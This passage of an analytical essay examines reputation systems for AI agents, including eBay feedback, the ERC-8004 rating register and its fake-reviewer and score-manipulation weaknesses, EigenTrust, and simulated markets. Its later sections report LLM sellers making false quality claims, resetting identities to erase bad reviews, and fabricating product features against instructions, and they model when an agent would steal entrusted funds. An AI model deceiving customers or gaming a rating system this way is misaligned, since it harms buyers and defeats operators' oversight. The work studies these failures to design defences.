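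eBay also allowed a buyer and a seller to withdraw their ratings by mutual agreement. This made sense when the two had cleared up a misunderstanding, but it also gave sellers a reason to retaliate. A seller who answered a justified complaint with a negative rating could then offer to withdraw both. The buyer had to choose between leaving an honest warning for strangers and keeping a clean record.

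Suppose that fear of retaliation keeps half of all dissatisfied buyers from complaining, and half of those who do complain later agree to withdraw their complaints. Only a quarter of dissatisfied buyers then leave a lasting complaint. If every satisfied buyer leaves a rating, the steady violator's share of negative ratings falls from 10% to 2.7%, though its conduct is no better. In Dellarocas's model, this loss of complaints quadruples how much buyers must value good service for ratings to work, from 4.3 times the cost of effort to about 17 times.

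Retaliation also undermines Dellarocas's advice on missing ratings. In the model, a marketplace does best to count a missing rating as positive, but the share of buyers who leave no rating is fixed regardless of the seller's conduct. If sellers can frighten buyers into silence, they get a positive rating for every complaint they suppress.

#### Changing who sees what, and when

A marketplace can keep buyers and sellers from rating each other in response to the ratings they receive. It can hide both ratings until each side has submitted one or a deadline has passed, or it can add a separate rating that only buyers give and that the seller cannot trace. eBay introduced separate buyer-only ratings in 2007 and published them only as averages. In 2008 it also stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

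Bolton and colleagues combined data from eBay and other sources with laboratory experiments and found that changing the flow of feedback could produce more accurate information, more trust and more efficient trade. The journal version of *Engineering Trust* (2013) reports the same improvements and discusses their implications for redesigning markets.

Hiding ratings until both parties have submitted theirs prevents retaliation, but a seller can still press the buyer to withdraw a rating once it appears. Showing only the average protects buyers poorly when a seller has few ratings. If ten ratings average 5.0 and the next sale brings the average down to 4.6, the seller knows who was unhappy. Publishing ratings in batches would make that buyer harder to identify.

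#### Who should hold the power to restore

eBay's experience suggests a rule for AI agents, which is that nobody the rated agent can put under pressure should have the power to restore its trust. The risk is greatest where agents rate one another, as in DRF, or sit on juries that judge one another's instructions, as in DynaTrust. An agent that can lower a colleague's score could offer to stop in exchange for a better rating. A customer who depends on an agent's operator for support or data is in a similar position.

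People in that position often know most about what went wrong, so a trust system should still accept their reports. A customer could report that the operator had fixed the problem, and an independent reviewer could then decide whether to count the violation for less. The original mark would stay in the log, so the operator could not erase it by pressuring the customer.

The company that runs the marketplace may not be neutral, even if it is hard to intimidate. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025) model a platform that earns a commission on each sale and find that it has an incentive to inflate ratings, because better ratings lead to more sales. A marketplace that takes a share of every job an agent completes would have the same incentive to restore agents too easily. The final decision on restoring an agent should therefore belong to a reviewer whose income does not depend on how much work the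 agent gets.

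## ERC-8004: a public register of ratings for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a public register in which almost anyone can rate any AI agent, whereas eBay took ratings only from people who had completed an auction. It runs on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers copy and check, so no single company holds the records. Anyone can add an entry for a small fee, and old entries stay in the ledger's history.

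*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed the register so that agents from different organisations could find and assess one another without a prior relationship. The register went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) counts more than twenty networks that now carry it, although the standard is still a draft.

### What the register holds

The design has three parts. An identity register gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. A reputation register stores ratings. A validation register is meant for independent checks, such as repeating a job and comparing the results, but the designers withdrew it for rework.

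People and programs act on a blockchain through wallets, which are accounts that anyone can create for free. Any wallet can rate any agent, unless it belongs to the agent's owner or to someone the owner has authorised to manage the agent. A rating consists of a number, up to two tags indicating what the number measures, and an optional link to a longer file, which can include a description of the task and proof of payment. The number can be negative and has almost no upper limit.

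An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* was stricter than the live version. It limited ratings to between 0 and 100, and a client needed the agent's signed permission to leave one. In the discussion thread, one participant urged the designers to drop the permission because it would not stop fake reviews. It could not stop fake praise, since an operator can sign permissions for its own fake customers. But it did stop strangers from giving bad ratings to an agent they had never worked with, and the live version has no such protection.

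The register has no official score. A built-in function returns the plain average of ratings from the reviewers the user lists, and companies calculate their own scores. The score in QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) uses only ratings between 0 and 100 with suitable tags and gives less weight to wallets with little history.

### Who uses it

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

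| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
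| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no link to a file. A group of 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC, share the same description of a trading agent. The shares of agents that list a service are small, and the shares with a working service may be smaller still, because Xiong and colleagues checked only that the file named a service.

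Bulk registration is not always deceptive. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate wallets. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are active. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 386,665 identities, more than twice as many as Xiong and colleagues, and its larger total is no better a measure.

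### How reliable are the fake-reviewer figures?

Security researchers call a set of false identities under one person's control a Sybil attack. A new wallet usually needs money from somewhere to pay its first fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked for such sets by tracing each reviewer's wallet to its first source of funds and flagging reviewers who shared a source.

Shared funding suggests common control but does not prove it. Many people fund their first wallet by withdrawing money from a cryptocurrency exchange, so two strangers who use the same exchange could look like one person. Xiong and colleagues give no error rate for their flags and do not discuss exchanges. The method can also miss fakes, because a careful operator could fund each wallet from a different source.

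The case is much stronger on BSC, where twenty reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about 74% of the network's total, for only 312 agents. Nearly three-quarters of these ratings had the same value, 70. Similarly, one operator on Base funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100. Only one of those wallets made any transactions afterwards.

The evidence from Ethereum is weaker. Flagged reviewers there wrote about three ratings each, compared with about 11 for the others, but both occasional customers and disposable fake accounts would write few ratings. Flagged ratings were most common among agents with a valid file and a listed service, 81% of which had at least one. Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers target the agents users are most likely to hire. But those agents probably also have the most real customers, so flagging real customers by mistake would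 produce the same pattern.

Payment records also can't show for certain which ratings are fake. On Base, 770 ratings came with proof of payment, and Xiong and colleagues flagged 713 of them. They could match 669 of the 770 to a payment on the blockchain, so at least 612 flagged ratings cite a real payment. The reviewers may have copied someone else's receipt or paid their own agents, but some may have been genuine customers. The percentages in the table therefore measure shared funding, and the true share of fakes could be lower or higher.

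### Can users compare the ratings?

Xiong and colleagues find that the register meets none of their four conditions for a trustworthy score. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, no one should be able to move the score at will with a small group of ratings, each rating must come from a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it earns.

Reviewers seem to use different scales, which can make a plain average of their ratings misleading. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) for an agent on Ethereum has a value of 80 and a comment praising the standardisation of agent interactions, which could be about ERC-8004 itself. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) for an agent on another network, Abstract, has a value of 5 and a warm comment about the agent's contribution to its community, so the reviewer was probably rating out of five. If one customer gives an agent 5 out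 of 5 and another gives it 100 out of 100, the plain average is 52.5, even though both gave the top score.

Besides giving ratings, reviewers use the number to report an agent's revenue in dollars, or to record a 1 if the agent responds to a request. If all these values were averaged, passing one response check would lower the score of an agent with a single rating of 95 to 48.

Looking at one tag at a time helps, but reviewers use the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" include marks out of five and marks out of 100. Xiong and colleagues recommend publishing a list that gives each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction (whether higher is better), and having the register reject values outside the range. That would keep revenue out of a quality score, but if a tag runs from 0 to 100, the register would still accept a 5 that the reviewer meant as 5 out of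 5.

### How one rating can change a score

With a plain average and no limit on values, one rating can move any score anywhere. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker who wants the average to become *T* submits

(n + 1) × T − n × m

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

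Limiting values to the range 0 to 100 stops this attack, but agents with few ratings remain vulnerable. Suppose an agent has ratings of 85, 88 and 90, and users hire only agents that score at least 90. The table shows the effect of one more rating under four rules. The prior is ten imaginary ratings of 50, which work like the starting counts in a Beta score.

| Rule | Score now | After a rating of 100 | After a rating of 0 | Ratings of 100 needed to reach 90 |
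|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 87.7 | 90.8 | 65.8 | 1 |
| Median | 88 | 89 | 86.5 | 2 |
| Average with prior | 58.7 | 61.6 | 54.5 | 41 |
| Average, at least 20 ratings required | None | None | None | 17 |

Among agents whose ratings appeared to use a 100-point scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each network needed only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

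Each defence has a drawback. With the prior, an honest newcomer needs 40 perfect ratings to reach a score of 90. A minimum count would leave almost every agent without a score. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that, as of 9 June 2026, about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no reviewers and only 35 of roughly 34,000 had five or more.

The median has a more serious fault as a measure of conduct, because it ignores bad ratings until they make up half the total. If customers rate acceptable actions 100 and violations 0, the steady violator has an average of 90 but a median of 100, the same as a faultless agent. Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a trimmed average, which leaves out the highest and lowest ratings. But trimming the top and bottom tenth would also give the steady violator 100, because its violations make up the whole bottom tenth.

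Limiting each reviewer's influence, which they also recommend, avoids this fault. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. Combining each reviewer's ratings of an agent into one would keep such repetition from adding weight, without hiding violations that many customers report. An attacker would then need more wallets, so this defence depends on making it expensive to add reviewers.

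### Ratings without a transaction

On each network, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so there is almost no evidence that the reviewers used the agents they rated. Reviewers might have paid without attaching a receipt, so Xiong and colleagues also searched the payment records on Base. There, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment used by x402, a common payment system for agents. These reviewers could still be honest, because some agents work for free or accept other forms of payment.

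Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that the register can verify. For payments, the register would have to confirm that the reviewer paid the rated agent before leaving the rating. This is difficult because several agents may share a wallet, and some marketplaces collect payments in a common account before passing them on.

A verified payment can still be part of a fraud. If a marketplace takes a 5% fee, an operator could pay its own agent $10 for an imaginary job and get $9.50 back, so a rating with a genuine receipt would cost 50 cents. The study also suggests giving more weight to larger payments, but that would count this as a $10 job. Weighting ratings by the fees the marketplace keeps would instead reflect the 50 cents the operator spent.

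### The price of a false rating

The median cost of submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. At Base prices, the 41 ratings needed to overcome the prior in the example would cost 11 cents. Statistical rules can protect a score from a stray rating, but they are a weak defence against someone who can submit many ratings at this price.

The median agent on Base with a traceable payment had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Manipulation is therefore cheap, but this comparison does not show that it is profitable, because an attacker would not collect the agent's past income. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether false ratings caused anyone to lose money.

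They suggest requiring reviewers to put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes their rating. This would make false ratings expensive, but someone would have to judge the disputes. The deposit would also discourage honest reviewers, who gain nothing from leaving a rating.

They also propose grouping reviewers by source of funds and limiting each group's influence. If an exchange counted as one source, thousands of unrelated customers might together have the influence of a single reviewer. Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested these changes.

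Ratings on one network do not count on another, and agents rated on both BSC and Base had unrelated scores on the two. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes to combine an agent's ratings from every network into one score. Without better defences, this would let an attacker damage an agent's reputation on Ethereum with ratings bought on Base for a twentieth of the price.

### EigenTrust: weighting raters by their own standing

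A different defence is to give more weight to raters who are themselves trusted. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed this in 2003 to reduce the spread of fake files in file-sharing networks. Each participant subtracts its bad experiences with a partner from its good ones and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides its trust among its partners in proportion to these results, so that the shares add up to 1. A participant's overall standing is

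standing of *j* = sum over all raters *i* of (standing of *i* × share of *i*'s trust given to *j*)

Each standing depends on the others, so a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the numbers settle.

Suppose agent A gives 75% of its trust to B and 25% to C, B gives all its trust to A, and C gives all its trust to B. The standings settle at 0.44 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.11 for C. B receives 0.33 from A and 0.11 from C. A contributes three times as much as C, despite giving B only 75% of its trust, because A has four times C's standing.

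This calculation alone does not stop fake agents. If every agent starts with equal standing and an attacker adds 97 agents that rate only one another, the fakes begin with 97% of the total standing and never pass any of it to A, B or C.

EigenTrust therefore needs trusted starting points. If A is the only one, all standing begins with A, and in each round 20% of the total returns to A while the ratings determine where the rest goes. The 97 fakes get nothing as long as no genuine agent rates them. If C is fooled into giving half its trust to one of the fakes, together they end up with about 18% of the total. Creating more fakes would not increase that share. But without the 20% return to A, C's mistake would eventually move all the standing to the fakes.

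The method identifies fake raters better than it detects occasional misconduct. If a customer has had 100 faultless jobs from one agent and 100 jobs from the steady violator, it would record net results of 100 and 80 and give the steady violator 44% of its trust. The standings also add up to 1 across the network, so they rank agents without showing how often each one breaks a rule.

ERC-8004 is not yet well suited to EigenTrust. OB-David found that most ratings on Ethereum come from ordinary wallets and that agents rarely rate one another. The register has no ratings of wallets, so ratings from a reviewer without a registered agent would carry no weight unless a user chose that reviewer as a starting point. Users can already get an average from the register that counts only reviewers they trust, which is a simple version of EigenTrust's approach. But someone must choose those reviewers, and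 if most users copied one company's list, that company would control access to work much as a central marketplace does.

### How an agent can recover from a bad rating

A reviewer can revoke a rating, which removes it from the register's average but leaves it visible in the history. Anyone can attach a response to a rating, for instance to show that the agent gave a refund or to label the rating as spam, but this does not change the average. If the reviewer refuses to revoke a false rating, or has lost access to the wallet used to post it, the agent's operator has nobody to appeal to. Companies that calculate scores can ignore the rating, but each has to decide for itself.

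Reviewers could also use the power to revoke ratings for extortion. Unlike an eBay buyer, an ERC-8004 reviewer with no registered agent has no rating to lose. A stranger could pay less than a cent to give an agent a terrible rating, demand $5 to revoke it, and then do the same from another wallet. In QuickNode's scoring, frequent revocations lower an agent's reliability score. This discourages operators from paying reviewers to withdraw ratings, but a hostile reviewer could lower an agent's score by repeatedly posting ratings and revoking them.

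The current software has no central authority, but that could change. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a version for the Filecoin network, has a designated owner and can be upgraded to replace its rules. An upgrade could introduce an appeals process or give the owner power over scores. The old ratings would still be in the blockchain's history, so outsiders could check whether a new score matched them.

### Selling an agent's reputation

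Each identity on the register is a token, a digital item that its owner can sell, and the ratings go to the buyer with it. The buyer does not necessarily get the software that earned those ratings, and an owner can point the file to a different service without selling anything. Gatta and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's identity on the register from its economic identity, and ERC-8004 provides only the first. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should also tie together the operator, the software version and the agent's permitted tasks.

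An operator who plans to retire an agent has a reason to keep its record clean until the end if they can sell that record. But the highest bidder may intend to abuse it, because one large fraud can be worth more than the extra income a good record brings an honest operator.

When an agent is sold, the register records the change of owner and clears the agent's payment wallet, so the buyer has to prove control of a new one. A company that calculates scores could then stop counting the good ratings from before the sale. It should keep counting the bad ones, because otherwise an operator could clear a bad record by transferring the agent between its own wallets. Keeping the bad ratings would do little harm to honest buyers, who can cheaply register a new agent instead of buying one with a bad record. Neither rule would affect platforms that register agents and pass them to users before any ratings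 arrive.

This rule fails if the seller hands over control of the wallet that holds the identity instead of transferring the identity itself. The register would then show no change of owner, and the buyer would keep every good rating.

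## Simulated markets: how language-model agents respond to reputation rules

Most ERC-8004 ratings come from ordinary wallets, and many may be fake, so they are weak evidence of how an AI agent behaves when its income depends on its reputation. Simulated markets are better for studying this because the experimenters set the payoffs and know which claims are false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called TruthMarketTwin, in which GPT-4o plays every buyer and seller.

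### A market where cheating pays

Each run has ten sellers, ten buyers and ten rounds. In each round, every seller decides how many high- and low-quality goods to make and how to advertise them. The platform fixes the price at $8 for goods advertised as high quality and $3 for the rest. Buyers learn the true quality only after paying, then give the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which becomes public after a delay. Sellers are instructed to maximise profit and told that they may advertise any quality, with no suggestion that they cheat.

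| Quality made | Quality advertised | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |

Cheating also earns a seller more from the same budget. A seller can spend $18 a round, which pays for four high-quality goods or nine low-quality ones. Selling the four honestly earns $16, while selling the nine as high-quality earns $54.

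Bad ratings did not reduce a seller's sales in this market, because the buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale and always did. A buyer gained $4 from a true claim of high quality and lost $4 from a false one, so buying everything was profitable as long as fewer than half of the claims were false. The instructions suggested that a higher rating might attract more buyers, but a seller that correctly maximised profit would have cheated on every sale from the first round. The experiment therefore tests how much GPT-4o cheats when cheating carries no penalty, and is weak evidence on whether ratings deter cheating.

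### Stated plans and actual sales

In every round, Lei and colleagues also asked each seller five hypothetical questions, each with one exploitative option and one compliant option. They kept the answers out of the seller's memory.

| Weakness | Exploitative option | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Last round | Switch to low quality before the market closes | 100% |
| Identity reset | Start again to clear bad reviews | 63.4% |
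| No history yet | Sell low quality while buyers know nothing | 43.4% |
| Reputation built cheaply | Cut prices to gain a high reputation fast | 23.2% |
| Rating delay | Act dishonestly before the ratings appear | 16.2% |

The wording probably explains some of these differences. The least popular option was the only one explicitly described as dishonest. In the question about identity resets, every seller read that it had many bad reviews for fraud, whether or not it did.

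The 23.2% figure comes from a question only about cutting prices to build a reputation, although sellers in this market could not set their own prices. Lei and colleagues define that weakness as honesty on cheap goods followed by cheating on expensive ones, so the figure does not measure it.

The sellers' actions were less extreme than their answers. About 26% of the goods they listed were low-quality but advertised as high quality. Together, they reset their identities 10.6 times per run, or roughly once per seller.

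The gap between answers and behaviour is widest in the last round. Every answer favoured switching to low quality, as if the sellers planned to exploit their reputations before leaving, as some eBay sellers seem to. But in the runs for which Lei and colleagues report production by round, the ten sellers together made only 10 to 13 low-quality goods in each round after the first, out of a possible 90. The sellers knew which round was the last, so a general switch would have caused an obvious jump in low-quality goods. They did mention deception more often in their written reasoning during the last three rounds.

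The gap ran the other way in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, whose models promised better conduct than they delivered.

### Staked claims

In another version of the market, a seller can stake $8 on a claim that its goods are high quality. A buyer who receives low quality can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. The seller then loses $2 on the sale instead of making $6, and the buyer ends up $3 ahead.

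The stake deters cheating only if challenges are likely enough. If a buyer challenges a false claim with probability *p*, the seller expects to earn 6 − 8*p* dollars from it. For a single sale, this is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale when *p* is above 25%. But the seller's budget covers nine false sales or only four honest ones, so nine staked false claims earn less than the honest total of $16 only when *p* is above 53%, assuming that the stakes themselves do not use up the budget. An operator who sets a deposit should therefore compare the total an agent could gain by cheating with the total it could earn honestly, because cheating often takes less time or money per job.

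| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and optional stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | 357 | 462 |
| True claims of high quality | 216 | 365 |
| False claims of high quality | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

False claims were about 70% lower in the market with stakes than in the market with ratings only, and buyers and sellers were both better off. Less cheating explains only a small part of the $1,101 rise in their combined gain, since turning 32 false sales into honest high-quality ones would add about $190. Most of the rise came from sellers making more goods. They spent about 64% of their budgets with ratings only and 92% with stakes. Some sellers lost a round's sales by resetting their identities, but that explains only part of the unspent money.

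Sellers made $84 from the 14 false sales, the full $6 each, which also suggests that no seller ever lost a stake. Unless the total leaves out penalties, either sellers cheated only on claims they had not staked, or buyers never challenged the false claims that were staked. Making stakes compulsory for important claims would prevent sellers from cheating on those claims without risking a stake. An operator could apply the same rule to an agent's riskiest actions.

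Lei and colleagues then posted messages to the sellers about rising platform fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment. With ratings alone, false claims ranged from 7 to 10 per run, far below the 46 in the market without messages. The runs with messages also let sellers talk to one another, so it is unclear what caused the drop. Stakes nearly eliminated false claims under the fee and loan messages but made little difference in the price war, where false claims averaged 8.0 with stakes and 9.8 without.

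Each average comes from five runs, and the results vary a good deal. In the ratings-only market, false claims made up 26% of listings in the runs with the five questions but 13% in the comparison with stakes. The paper does not explain the difference.

GPT-4o is also an old model, released in May 2024. Researchers have since run related experiments on newer models, including Gemini-2.5-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.4-Mini, but not on any model close to the strongest of December 2026.

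### Penalties based on unreliable complaints

Stakes work only if somebody can establish what the buyer received. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a platform that can't check whether a jacket is waterproof and whose only evidence is buyers' complaints. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

Their rule, called CARP, gives each seller a score between 0 and 1. After each round, the score recovers by a fixed share of its distance from 1, and the platform then subtracts a penalty:

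penalty = c × (1 + λ × score) × (complaint rate − τ)

No penalty applies if the complaint rate is below the tolerance τ. Yang and colleagues set τ at 7.5%, which is 1.5 times the 5% rate at which satisfied buyers complain by mistake. A platform could estimate that 5% rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as most sellers are nearly honest. The number *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty.

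The factor λ makes penalties harsher for sellers with high scores. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. With their value of about 3.6, the penalty for each excess complaint is 4.6 times as large at a score of 1 as at a score of 0. They chose the strength of this effect themselves because it cannot be estimated from complaints alone.

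The tolerance protects honest sellers in the simulation. They kept all their sales under CARP, but only 89% when the tolerance was removed. They kept 96% under a moving average or a Beta score, and 91% under a penalty proportional to all complaints. The tolerance protects small sellers less reliably. An honest seller with 100 sales in a round has about a 13% chance of receiving mistaken complaints on more than 7.5% of them, while for one with 1,000 sales the chance is negligible.

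The tolerance also has a serious flaw. If *q* is the share of satisfied buyers who complain and *d* is the share of misled buyers who do, then a seller can avoid any penalty on average up to a

tolerated violation rate = (τ − q) / (d − q)

If half of the buyers misled by an unknown seller complain, that seller can mislead 5.6% of its buyers without penalty. Under Yang and colleagues' assumption about trusted sellers, only about 11% of the buyers misled by a seller with a perfect score complain, so that seller can mislead 43% without penalty. The harsher penalty does not prevent this, because it multiplies an excess of zero.

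The steady violator would therefore keep a perfect score once it had one. Its complaint rate would be 5.6%, well within the tolerance. Even if every buyer misled by an unknown seller complained, the violator's complaint rate at a perfect score would be only 6.7%. The single lapse in the other test record would also go unpunished on average, which is more reasonable. A platform could catch steady violators by testing a random sample of claims from its best-rated sellers.

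### Do models respond to the penalty?

Yang and colleagues tested four models (Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash) as merchants writing product listings. The products came from real catalogues, so the experimenters could check each claim against the full record. Competition led the merchants to lie, with fabrication rates ranging from 63% to 80% even when they were told to list only genuine features.

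The reputation penalty alone left the models' rate of fabrication almost unchanged, even though their instructions explained that sales depended on reputation and they could see both figures fall. In theory, a merchant that wants to maximise its long-run sales should lie less once lying reduces them.

Fabrication dropped sharply only when software added a short note after a fall in the merchant's reputation. The note attributed the fall to the merchant's last change to its listing and included an instruction to reverse that change. When the note stayed in place after the first fall, fabrication was 57 and 62 percentage points lower for the two open models, and 17 and 34 points lower for the two closed ones, than when merchants received a neutral note and no penalty. When the note disappeared after one round, merchants started fabricating again as soon as their scores recovered.

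Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, because the note never mentions truthfulness. I think obedience is at least as good an explanation. The note gives the merchant a direct instruction, and a version that appeared in every round made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. The experiment did not test the original note, shown at the same moments, without a penalty, a comparison that would have separated the two explanations.

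Explaining the incentive had much less effect than the note. When the prompt said that false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer sales, the merchants often gave this as a reason to correct themselves, yet fabrication stayed near 50%. Operators can't count on an agent to behave better just because it sees its trust score. The penalty still protected buyers, because dishonest merchants with low scores sold less.

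The merchants were also bad at exploiting the tolerance. When Yang and colleagues told them to lie as much as possible without triggering a penalty, they lied too much, fabricating 47% to 77% of the features they added. Under CARP, they misled 24% to 35% of buyers. Yang and colleagues calculate that a perfectly calibrated liar would mislead only 2.3%, but that calculation appears to use one complaint rate for all merchants, so it leaves out the advantage of a perfect score, which a more capable model might find.

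### When betrayal pays

Neither experiment let an agent build a valuable reputation over hundreds of jobs and then weigh it against one large theft. Gatta and colleagues analyse that choice mathematically. An agent's reputation determines how much business it handles, and it earns a fee on that business. At any time it can instead steal part of the money in its care and start again under a new name. It stays honest as long as

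value of current name − β × value of new name ≥ gain from betrayal − cost of new identity

The value of a name is all the income the agent expects to earn with it, including from any later thefts. The patience factor β is how much a dollar in the next period is worth to the agent today.

In a dollar version of Gatta and colleagues' numerical example, an agent with a perfect reputation handles $10,000 a period. It earns a 6% fee, or $600, and could steal 70%, or $7,000. A new identity costs $500 and attracts only $100 of business a period. For simplicity, this version assumes that reputations change so slowly that the new identity never attracts much more.

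If β is 0.95, honest work is worth 600 / 0.05 = $12,000. Betrayal is worth $6,614, which is $7,000 less $500 for the new identity, plus $114 in later fees, so the agent stays honest. If β is 0.90, honest work is worth $6,000 and betrayal is worth $6,554, so the agent steals the money.

With β at 0.90, the same agent would have stayed honest if its reputation had been weaker, because below about $4,460 of business a period, the $500 cost of a new identity is enough to deter it from stealing. A better reputation brings in more future fees, but it also lets the agent steal more, and in this example the amount it can steal grows faster. This happens whenever the share an agent can steal, multiplied by 1 − β, is greater than its fee. An operator who allows ever larger transactions as trust scores rise may therefore be increasing the temptation to steal.

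The scoring rule also matters, because an agent that keeps its name after a betrayal may keep most of its business. Under the moving average in Microsoft's toolkit, one betrayal lowers a perfect score only to 0.90. In Gatta and colleagues' example, business grows with the square root of the score, so the agent would still handle about $9,500 a period after stealing $7,000 and would not need to pay for a new identity. Forcing the agent to start again usually makes betrayal less attractive, as their simulations confirm.

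### Why newcomers have to start with little trust

The patient agent stayed honest partly because a new name was worth so little. If newcomers instead handled $1,200 a period, an agent could steal 70% of that ($840), pay $500 for another name, and repeat this every period. It would net $340 each time, while an honest newcomer would earn $72. Betrayal would then be worth about $12,960 to the established agent, more than the $12,000 from honest work, even with β at 0.95.

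Friedman and Resnick (2001) concluded in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* that a large degree of cooperation can still emerge when people can easily change their names, but through a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from members with good reputations. Friedman and Resnick call this an inherent social cost, since honest newcomers bear it too.

Microsoft's toolkit and Hood's draft both start new agents near the middle of the scale. That is safe only if a middle score gives access to very little, or if new identities are expensive. A new agent whose owner has posted a deposit could reasonably start higher, because the owner would lose the deposit if the agent disappeared.

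### Deposits, limits and accountable owners

Operators can discourage betrayal by making it cost more or yield less. The table shows what it would take to keep the agent with $10,000 of business honest, at two levels of patience. The deposit figures assume that tying up money costs the agent 3% a period.

| Remedy | β = 0.90 | β = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit that the agent forfeits | $790 | $4,140 |
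| Most money the agent may hold at once | $9,200 | $4,970 |
| Penalty on the owner after a betrayal | $550 | $3,520 |

Deposits are simple to enforce if somebody can prove the betrayal, and they work even when nobody knows who owns the agent. But they make honest work less profitable. In Gatta and colleagues' model, an honest agent never puts more effort into its work when the required deposit rises, and may put in less. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents betrayal, and suggest paying interest on it or accepting assets that the agent has little other use for. If tying up the money costs enough, a larger deposit can increase an established agent's temptation to betray, although in the simplified model it never turns an honest agent into a dishonest one.

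A client could limit how much money the agent holds at once, without tying up the agent's capital, by paying for a large job in stages and checking the work before each payment. The fees stay the same as long as the total amount of work does, but the checks take time, and some jobs cannot be split. For example, a transfer of a customer database is either allowed or not.

A penalty on the owner costs honest agents nothing, while a registration fee would deter betrayal equally well but charge every newcomer. The penalty requires a verified owner whom a court or marketplace can reach. An owner could also hide behind a series of companies, which would recreate the problem of cheap identities among owners.

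For most business uses, I would combine a limit with an accountable owner, and I would use deposits only on open networks where owners are anonymous. The limit should fall as an agent's retirement date approaches, because the agent has less future income to lose by misbehaving.

This calculation, like the theories of seller reputation, fits an agent's operator better than the agent itself, at least if most agents respond to lost sales as weakly as the merchants in Yang and colleagues' study did.

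### What accurate scores did in negotiations

In Sarker and colleagues' study, agents could identify a saboteur from their own trust scores, but they reached more agreements only when they received advice on using those scores.

Four honest agents and one saboteur negotiated 20 different projects in a row, with up to 15 rounds for each. A deal needed four votes, so the honest agents could pass one without the saboteur. Every project had several deals acceptable to all of them. After each project, the agents updated their scores in one of three ways. They could report good and bad behaviour and let software calculate a Beta score, or they could rate one another by a fixed set of criteria or by criteria of their own. Both kinds of rating fed into a moving average that gave the old score a 70% weight.

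By the fifth project, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments in the main setting. The Beta score was the most dependable of the three methods across the two models. The method that worked best for one model worked worst for the other.

A rule with a fixed limit can miss a bad agent even when the scores rank agents correctly. The honest agents' Beta scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 because agents reported much less bad behaviour than good. DynaTrust isolates agents that score below 0.3, so it would never have isolated the saboteur. An operator who uses ratings from other agents should therefore set the limit after seeing how the scores of known good and bad agents are distributed.

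Advice on using the scores helped Grok-4.1-Fast but made little difference to Gemini-2.5-Flash, the other main model. In groups with one stubborn but honest negotiator, Grok's agreement rate rose from 45.5% without scores to 68.5% with scores and advice. Sarker and colleagues also gave Grok agents the advice along with scores formed by other Grok agents that hadn't received it. Agreement was 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points higher than with the same scores and no advice, so the improvement came from how the agents used the scores, not from better scores.

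Accurate scores and advice on using them were both necessary. When agents had the advice but every score was fixed at 0.5, or changed at random before each project, their agreement rates did not differ significantly from those of agents without scores.

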